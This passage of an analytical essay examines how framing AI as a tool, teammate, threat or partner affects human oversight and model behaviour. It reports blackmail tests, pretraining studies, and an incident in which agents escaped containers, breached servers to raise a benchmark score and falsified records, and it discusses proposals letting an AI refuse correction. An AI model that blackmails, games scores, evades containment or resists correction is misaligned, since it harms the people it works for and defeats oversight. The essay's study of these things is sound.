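The managers' behaviour fits the third explanation poorly. If the label had made ALEX-3 seem more competent, they should have felt more confident about signing off and asked for fewer second opinions. Their confidence did not rise detectably, and managers at firms with AI on the org chart asked for more second opinions. Wiles told Human Resources Director that managers don't necessarily think the work is good: "they're just sort of like, it's already not my job." Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether perceived mind explains who gets the blame, and their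 results did not support it.

Shifted blame is a better explanation, but the order of events is uncertain because managers divided up the responsibility after finishing the review. Some may have skimmed because they thought the errors were ALEX-3's problem, while others may have realised they had done badly and then blamed ALEX-3.

A manager with no psychological bias could also check less if the AI takes some of the blame for errors. Suppose checking a document takes $20 worth of time, and there is a 5 percent chance that it contains an error that would cost the manager $500 in blame. Checking saves $25 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the AI takes half the blame, checking saves only $12.50, which is less than the manager's time is worth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which workers check less for broadly similar rational reasons.

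People can also become less attentive without shifting any blame. In an experiment on visual inspection, people who worked with a robot teammate found about three in five defects, compared with four in five for people who worked alone. According to The Psychologist, both groups searched for about as long and said they felt responsible for the task, but those with a robot seem to have noticed less. Dietlind Helene Cymek, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by SHRM that teamwork can reduce motivation because "the individual contribution is not as visible". The experiment compared working with a robot and working alone, so it shows that having a partner can reduce attention, but not whether calling a robot a partner has the same effect.

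The false alarms in the ALEX-3 experiment also suggest that managers were reading less carefully, because a smaller share of their flags were correct. If they had only become more lenient, they would have flagged fewer passages, and the ones they did flag should have been the clearest errors.

Working with AI doesn't always make people lazy. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks watched 28 people brainstorm in seven groups with a chatbot's help. A few left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to develop their own ideas. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and its findings may not apply to checking work, since coming up with ideas is more enjoyable than looking for mistakes in a budget.

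*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies of 400 people each, which have the best design for separating blame from effort. In the first, participants screened investments for a venture capital fund with an AI that the researchers called either a tool or a teammate. In the second, participants moderated online content, and the researchers randomly varied both the label and how accountable participants were for the result. If accountability removes the effect of the teammate label, shifted blame is probably a large part of the cause. If people put in less effort even when they know they are accountable, the cause is more likely to be attention or trust.

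Nosratabadi reports that the teammate label increased loafing in both studies. The description of the data doesn't include the size of the effect or whether accountability reduced it, so these studies support the direction of the ALEX-3 result but provide little evidence about how important it is or what caused it.

### Giving every agent an owner

Wiles and Fuller disagree far more about the word "employee" than about how to supervise AI agents. Wiles advises companies to have a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with clear limits, regular evaluations and a human who remains responsible for the risk.

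Making a named person responsible for the work would deal with the shifting of blame, but it probably wouldn't make people check more carefully. The managers who thought they were using a tool took most of the responsibility for the documents themselves and still missed about six in ten errors.

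## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

AI models learn from human writing, so the threat frame could influence them directly, through novels, film plots, news reports about rogue software and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers.

The idea drew wide attention because of a test in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Researchers at Anthropic gave each model control of a fictional company's email, which contained a plan to replace the model and evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Machines that fight their own shutdown are common in fiction, so it was natural to ask whether the models had learned the behavior there.

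### How a model could learn what "an AI" does

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The model can then plausibly continue almost any document, whether a recipe, a court ruling or a ghost story.

In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on example conversations and reward answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also have it practise on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding, and reinforce the approaches that succeed, a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. Some developers add midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on a smaller, selected body of text.

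A pretrained model continues a text with the sort of thing that followed similar text in its training data. If the AIs in that data usually resist being shut down, the model is more likely to describe resistance when it continues a text that begins, "You are an AI, and your operators will shut you down tonight." It doesn't need to hate people or want to survive to do this. Non-fiction could have the same effect, because a paper warning that AIs will hide their goals also describes AIs hiding their goals.

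In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, hypothesised that training models on predictions that AI will misbehave makes them more likely to do so. Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. If he is right, training on text about well-behaved AIs should make models behave better.

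### Four models trained on different text

Researchers can't remove science fiction from a finished model to see what changes, so Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their own models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

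One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of characters such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two models trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science-fiction passages and film plots.

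The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its own successor can either make it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the models applied what they had learned to new scenarios.

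The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column shows the results after the researchers had post-trained the models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
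| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Bad-AI documents raised the rate of bad behaviour by only six points on the questions they were written for and not at all on the others. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the models trained on ordinary text and on bad-AI documents showed little overall preference between good and bad behaviour.

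The drop from 45 to 31 percent is the most direct evidence here that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the blocklist removed fiction, journalism and technical warnings together, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the Terminator image.

### A surprise after post-training

After identical post-training, a model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly chose the misaligned answer less often than one trained on ordinary text, by 21 to 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every story about rogue AI from the training data could be a mistake.

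The results were closer to what Turner's hypothesis predicts when the researchers added bad-AI documents only in the last tenth of training or later. Models trained this way chose the misaligned answer on the article questions 67 to 74 percent of the time before post-training and about 42 percent afterwards. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run, so some of the odder differences may be due to chance.

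Other parts of training can affect a model's behavior as much as documents about AI. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that was not trained on their documents. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned answer 8 percent of the time, about as often as the model given good-AI documents.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained models on fiction alone, using public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. Much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, and the other documents closely resembled the test. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) proposes improving the "imagination diet" of AI models, but on this evidence, more positive stories alone would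 not be enough.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why one of the company's commercial models had misbehaved. Training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Training for other skills might have caused the misbehavior as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

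The researchers think gaps in Claude's safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. At the time, nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test Claude was working on its own and sending emails. In their account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

The result of a related test fits this account well. Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves more thoroughly than how AIs in general behave.

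Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model had learned about AIs. They trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The best combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many were about difficult conversations, and the narrator described how the character kept calm, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism.

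The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also take the fact that reinforcement learning made the models behave better as evidence against the first two explanations. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that harmlessness training had rewarded blackmail, but a weaker one against the idea that blackmail was a side effect of training for other skills, because the experiment used only exercises aimed at harmlessness.

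Another kind of training text also reduced misbehaviour, and did so more efficiently than stories. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent, averaged over three tests that included blackmail. Training on examples in which an AI simply resisted temptations similar to those in the tests reduced it only to 15 percent. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. The reasons seem to have mattered more than whether the training text was a story.

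### What Anthropic told the public

Many news reports explained Claude's behavior more simply, as the result of stories about AI. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Leistner's (2026) headline was *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered such text the primary cause.

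This explanation came from Anthropic rather than from journalists. The company wrote on X that Claude had first picked up the behavior from online writing that shows AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". In the same post, quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*, it added that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but also wasn't making it better. Most headlines left out the point about post-training, the part of the process that Anthropic controlled.

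The two explanations are compatible, since the model may have learned the behaviour from stories while weak safety training failed to prevent it. But the experiments are much better evidence that positive stories reduce blackmail than that evil-AI stories caused it. Positive stories could reduce blackmail even if the behaviour came from elsewhere, just as the advice conversations reduced it. The model could also have learned it from the many examples in its pretraining data of people blackmailing each other when cornered. To test directly whether evil-AI stories were the source, Anthropic would have to pretrain a large model without them and then run the blackmail test.

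Anthropic has since reported great progress on the original test, including a misbehaviour rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models from several companies in simulated workplaces. For example, some models helped a user cover up fraud, which is not how AI usually goes wrong in films.

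### Weaker effects at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested whether the findings from Tice's small models would hold for a model closer to a commercial one. They took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's good-AI documents, another on the same number of bad-AI documents and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

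On Tice's own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study and smaller still on the textbook questions. On more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The good-AI model did better on a version of the blackmail test, but the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. All three models had similar average scores on tests where they worked as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

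The blackmail result partly supports Anthropic, since good-AI documents helped there too. But it also casts some doubt on the claim that evil-AI stories cause blackmail, because the model trained on bad-AI documents did at least as well on that test, and on every other chat test, as the model trained on neither set. Researchers at OpenAI suggest that documents about either kind of AI may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

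### The case that post-training dominates

Critics had told the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about how advanced AI might go wrong, that such scenarios might come true by ending up in training data. The group responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the 2026 experiments, and called pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's overall alignment. It pointed out that Claude, unlike most fictional robots, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. When Claude did misbehave, for instance by flattering users, the group said the cause was more often something that post-training had rewarded.

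The group also discussed an earlier Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often games its tasks, and another on fake documents saying that it never does. The first version gamed a difficult task more often. Even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the difference.

AI Futures Project expects the balance to shift further towards post-training as companies use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning. It thinks the greater danger, which doesn't depend on stories about AI, is that an AI rewarded for finishing difficult tasks will come to treat rules as obstacles.

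This argument is strongest for situations that post-training covers. The blackmail test was hard for Claude because its safety training had hardly covered that kind of work, and a model trained mostly on chats may behave well in chats and badly elsewhere. The argument also doesn't explain why Tice's good-AI documents still had a large effect after post-training, though it included no reinforcement learning.

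### What could reconcile the results

The studies used different documents. Tice's documents, which OpenAI reused, mostly described AIs choosing one action over another in particular scenarios. Anthropic's documents described a character called Claude in detail, including its values and the reasons for its choices, and later training reinforced the same character. A model may apply what it learns about itself to new situations more readily than what it learns about AIs in general.

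The studies also differed in the training that followed the documents. OpenAI trained its models on maths and code, which did little to encourage them to act on what they had learned about good AIs. Anthropic used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Tice's models had no reinforcement learning.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much later training matters, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In one version of the training documents, AI dispatchers follow a charter that shares work out fairly and ignores price, while in another they choose the cheapest crews.

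The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive to follow. When they later tested one of their largest models on cases where the motives conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

But when 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, favoured the cheap crew, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

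Baines and colleagues also found that the documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced the examples. In one model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with examples but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. This resembles the fading that OpenAI saw. The invented task is simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the results suggest that documents about AI matter most when later training is consistent with them or doesn't settle the question.

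Anthropic's experience suggests that a few hundred good examples would not override decades of science fiction, since about 10,000 examples of AIs resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. The shipping examples may have worked better because they covered exactly the task in the test, while real AI agents meet situations that nobody has prepared for.

How researchers measured behaviour also matters. Choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and a model can give the right answer without acting on it. The largest effects come from the simplest test because Tice's models were too small for realistic agent tests.

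### Learning from human characters

Stories can change how a model behaves even if they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with short stories that had only human characters. In some, a helpful person gives good advice until someone insults them, then starts giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which followed this pattern. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite.

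When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model was more likely to pick up the helpful characters' habit. Across many experiments, models picked up more from characters who resembled the assistant they already played.

If the same is true of AI characters, the Terminator may be a less dangerous influence than HAL 9000, who is polite, competent and helpful until the mission is at risk. Nobody has tested this. The researchers also trained the model on their stories after its ordinary training had finished, which probably gave the stories much more influence than they would have had among billions of other pages.

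### Telling the AI that it is a trusted colleague

A developer or employer can also frame the relationship in the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it starts work. Hryszko (2026) tested the effect of such framing in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, using a simplified version of the blackmail scenario. The title comes from Arthur C. Clarke's explanation that contradictory orders drove the computer HAL to break down and kill. Hryszko argues that developers create a similar contradiction when they train models both to please users and to suspect them.

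The model played Alex, an AI that manages a company's email and discovers the chief executive's affair and a plan to replace Alex. Only one paragraph of the prompt changed between versions, while Alex's goal, its permitted actions and the emails stayed the same. The neutral version gave facts such as the company's office locations. In the trust version, Alex read that colleagues had valued its judgement for 18 months and considered it "a trusted collaborator". In the distrust version, staff doubted whether they could rely on AI, and a performance review would decide Alex's future.

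Four models each went through 200 trials per version, for a total of 2,400. The table shows how often they blackmailed someone or did something else coercive, such as sabotage.

| Model | Neutral | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trust paragraph cut Gemini's rate by more than half, far more than chance would explain. The distrust paragraph made no detectable difference, perhaps because the emails already contained a serious threat to Alex.

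The other three models misbehaved too rarely to show whether the wording affected their behavior. Claude's rates amount to four, three and six trials out of 200. Hryszko calculates that reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between Claude's neutral and trust results would take about 10,800 trials per version. GPT-4o's rate was already zero, so it could not fall, but it could have risen under distrust and did not.

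These models' written reasoning sometimes still changed. With the trust paragraph, Claude wrote about leverage or bargaining in 40 percent of trials instead of 80 percent, and about ethics in 88 percent instead of 57 percent. With the distrust paragraph, GPT-4o wrote about leverage in 54 percent of trials instead of 20 percent. Hryszko thinks such changes could make a model safer even if its actions stay the same. That is possible, but a prompt about trust and colleagues may simply make a model write more about them.

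It is also unclear which part of the trust paragraph affected Gemini. Besides describing Alex as a valued collaborator, it included the sentence "You are not being tested or evaluated," which might change a model's behavior on its own. Hryszko could have separated the two effects by adding that sentence to all three versions. The result also fits Anthropic's explanation, since a thriller about a cornered AI is less likely to open in a workplace where everyone gets on.

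Another 600 trials with Gemini compared versions with and without a private space for reasoning. With the space, the trust paragraph lowered the rate of coercion from 42 to 20 percent. Without the space, the rate fell from 42 to 35 percent, which could be due to chance. Hryszko concludes that the model has to reason at length for the framing to work. But the difference between the two reductions could also be due to chance (p is about 0.12, calculated from the published rates), so a larger experiment is needed to test the conclusion.

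If the effect on Gemini is real, companies could call the program a colleague in its prompt but not in front of their staff, some of whom may check its work less carefully if it is called that. For example, the prompt can describe Alex as a trusted member of the team while the people who approve its emails know it as software.

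## Which framing do the arguments favour?

People arguing about framing often confuse the effect of a description with its accuracy. An employer who calls a program a colleague in its prompt, but software when talking to staff, has chosen each description for its effect. That doesn't settle whether the program really is a colleague. Similarly, a critic who says that warnings about AI spread panic may be right without having shown that AI is safe.

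The table lists what would make each of the four main positions accurate, and what good its supporters hope it will do.

| Position | What would make it accurate | What good it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminator image | Machines could turn on people and attack them | A vivid picture makes people take the danger seriously |
| Threat language without the film | Capable AI could do grave harm that its developers fail to prevent | Governments and companies take precautions in time |
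| Colleague or partner | AI can share work with people and keep its side of a bargain | Cooperation gives both sides less reason to fight |
| Ordinary technology | Laws and safeguards like those for other products can control AI | People demand rules because they believe rules can work |

### Fiction in place of history

The Terminator image is inaccurate because it attributes the danger to malice and robot bodies, and the argument about badly specified goals requires neither. It also makes it easy for opponents to mock these concerns. The cryptographer Matthew Green divided people who worry about AI safety into those concerned about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times".

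The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that people judge an unfamiliar risk by whatever examples come easily to mind. Very few new technologies have threatened to end the world, so people turn to films. Drezner was surprised only that they don't mention *The Terminator* more often. Experts turn to films too. In the *Financial Times*, Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI task force, compared AI with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and also mentioned *Jurassic Park*.

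This explains the habit well but is a weak defence of this film. A story can substitute for a missing precedent only if its mechanism is roughly right, and HAL 9000 and Hogarth's virus laboratory are both closer than a robot with a gun.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says he thinks lurid language also did political damage. He says some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and made a backlash inevitable. This is his impression, and he runs Anthropic, which some of the "extreme actions" he objects to would have restrained. A change of government in Washington also explains much of the backlash, independently of the language used.

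### A breach without malice

The argument for describing AI as a threat, without film imagery, is that the description is accurate. This argument has three premises: developers cannot reliably make a system pursue the goals they intend, a capable system with the wrong goal may resist or evade correction, and such a system could become powerful enough to succeed.

Mustafa Suleyman's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) describes an incident that year that bears on all three. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to get the highest score they could on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, and had meant to keep each agent sealed in its own container. The agents built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. They broke into the servers of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts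 AI models, to find out how to do better on the benchmark. They also falsified records of what they had done.

The incident is strong evidence for the first premise and good evidence for the second, since the agents hid their actions from the people who might have stopped them. It is much weaker evidence for the third, because investigators found out what they had done and nobody died. The incident also fits the paperclip argument far better than *The Terminator*, because the agents had no bodies or grudges and were only trying to raise a score.

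A warning about an unlikely disaster can be accurate if it states the odds honestly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers estimated about a 19 percent chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. This figure, which reflects the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement, justifies saying that such a disaster could happen and that many researchers take it seriously, but not that it will happen.

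### Does the warning start a race?

Even an accurate warning may do harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous in itself, because it can start a race or speed one up. Competitors in a race have reason to skimp on safety and to stop talking to each other.

Their objection was to the language of racing, but AI can be described as a threat without describing a race. A government told that whoever builds a powerful system first will dominate has a reason to hurry, while one told that nobody will be able to control it, including whoever builds it, has a reason to slow down and to want its rivals to slow down too. But governments usually hear both messages together, because a system powerful enough to escape its makers would also be very useful to an army that managed to control it. Officials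 who put the chance of losing control at 10 percent may accept that risk so that they can build the system before someone else does.

American politicians' reactions in September 2026 give little support to the objection that warnings about AI make governments race harder. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that the Democratic senator Chris Murphy condemned a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. These remarks come from a single week, and Cruz could want guardrails and still want to beat China. Nobody has measured whether warnings have this effect, so the objection is a good reason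 to avoid mentioning rivals in a warning, but not to withhold it.

### Who gains from the warning?

AI companies issue many of the warnings about AI, and critics suspect that these are advertising. A warning that AI could destroy the world also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. Krystle Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses Anthropic of turning its model's bad behaviour into hype, on the theory that a company can sell more solutions if the problem looks more threatening.

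A speaker's motive affects how much a claim should count as evidence, though it cannot make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger. The reader also thinks a company would issue warnings 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings help sales either way. The company's warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 13 percent. If a warning that makes the speaker lose a job is five times as likely when the danger is real, it should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

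Coxon's resignation looks like the second kind of warning, but a weaker one than those numbers suggest. These companies employ thousands of people, so someone would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Coxon's posts received 142 million views, but their readers saw nothing from the employees who disagreed and stayed.

VandeHei and Allen defend the companies better when they argue that staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them and may be alarmed by something real. They also describe companies panicking about public hostility, which would be odd if the warnings were an advertising campaign. The sensible response is to ask what the staff have seen. People who suspect marketing and people who believe the warning both have reason to want outside testing of unreleased models.

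### Could any evidence refute it?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes the accuracy of the most extreme version of the threat frame. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods give AI alien goals, and that a superintelligent AI with such goals would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the debate.

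Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables where it needs data. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the good behaviour of today's models, arguing that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. That is possible, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They also argue that the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, look human rather than alien.

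This argument is partly persuasive, because no behaviour could count against a theory that treats good behaviour as a disguise and bad behaviour as confirmation. But people trust coworkers because they have long experience of them, and they have only a few years' experience of AI agents. Human motives are not reassuring either. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a superintelligent person with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

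Another dispute is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, something nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". This is a good reply to the claim that AI goals are unpredictable, but it doesn't address the risk that a developer trains for the wrong thing, such as a high score by any means.

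The most important disagreement for policy is whether people will get more than one chance to make powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to resist, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that can resist. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI resembles Microsoft today, too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but unable to take over the world. They think people can notice problems and fix them during that period.

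The Hugging Face breach looks like an event from that middle period, and it supports part of each side's argument. Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking as a plausible future risk, and the agents were chasing a score. The breach also does not contradict their remark that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. But the agents coordinated, broke out and covered their tracks, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear, among other things, an AI that evades the people in charge of it. The breach supports a warning about agents that evade control, but it comes nowhere near showing that extinction is certain. People on either side could make the argument easier to settle by stating in advance which behaviour, in which models, would change their minds.

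### A trading partner with different goals

The most developed argument for treating AI as a partner, by Salib and Goldstein, starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. They assume companies will build AI systems as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with ours. Under current law, the company owns the system and may switch it off or retrain it. The company will usually want to, since an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first.

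They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show what one side gains from each choice.

| One side's choice | If the other keeps the peace | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 5 | 0 |
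| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. If such deals are worth 2 to each side, each gets 5 when both keep the peace, more than the 4 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner.

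Mutual attack is still a stable outcome in this example, because neither side gains by keeping the peace with an attacker. Each side has to think the other is more likely than not to be peaceful. The deals also have to stay valuable as AI improves. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still sell their work to machines that are better at everything, much as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But that principle shows only that trading is better than not trading. A much stronger AI could compare trading with taking what it needs, and if attacking were worth 8 in the table, the contracts would not protect anyone. Salib and Goldstein themselves write that these rights are "not a panacea".

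In their proposal, two parties with conflicting interests sign contracts because they don't trust each other. This also has little to do with the AI coworkers that companies advertise. They reject giving AIs a right not to be switched off as a way of preventing conflict, partly because people could not credibly promise to honour it. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers correct a misaligned model by changing those numbers, so an AI that owned them could refuse the correction.

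### Responsibility and the off switch

Critics of AI rights worry first about responsibility. Pope Leo XIV called machines "tools, not persons" in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, reported in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity".

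Corporations are faceless too, and people regularly sue them. An AI that owned property could give victims a source of compensation. But a company could also set up its AI as a legal person with very little money, then send injured customers to it for compensation. Air Canada tried something similar with its chatbot, although no law allowed it.

Blame can shift without a change in the law. O'Donnell reports that the public widely blamed Claude for a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran, although all signs pointed to a series of human errors. Some managers in Wiles's experiment also took less responsibility when the work came from an AI "employee".

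Leo preferred to frame AI as a tool, but he still worried about its dangers. In the Vatican's text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, he urges governments to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also says that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

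The other worry is that an AI with rights could go to court to stay switched on. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law already lets governments restrict people's liberty for public safety, through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention. Pausing an AI and storing its weights is reversible, so they think US law would permit it even for an AI with a right to continued existence. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The kind of corporate status that Salib and Goldstein propose avoids this problem, because a state can dissolve a corporation.

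Alexander and Simon make a good legal case, but their scheme would be dangerous if a fast-moving system could delay an emergency pause by appealing. It would work if the law allowed the pause first and a hearing later. They do not propose rights for today's language models, and they describe their work as a plan B in case someone builds an AI that qualifies as a person.

### The quarrel over Claude's welfare

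Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks developers can lose control of a model well before any court gets involved. He objects to the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which the company writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being whose interests matter morally) and that the question deserves caution. After retiring an older model, Claude Opus 3, Anthropic interviewed it about its preferences and gave it a blog.

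He objects that Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, and that people then take this uncertainty as a sign of an inner life. He also objects that Anthropic encourages Claude to imitate human traits, so that it acts "like a colleague or friend" and seems to have desires. His third objection is that consciousness probably requires a living body. He therefore warns that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to contain.

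The first objection is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence when its developer has trained it to make them. But the same applies to a model trained to deny that it has feelings, so the objection does not support Suleyman's flat statement that AIs "are not conscious". He concedes that the science is unsettled. If it is, Anthropic's wording is closer to the evidence than his, even if the probability that AIs are conscious is very low.

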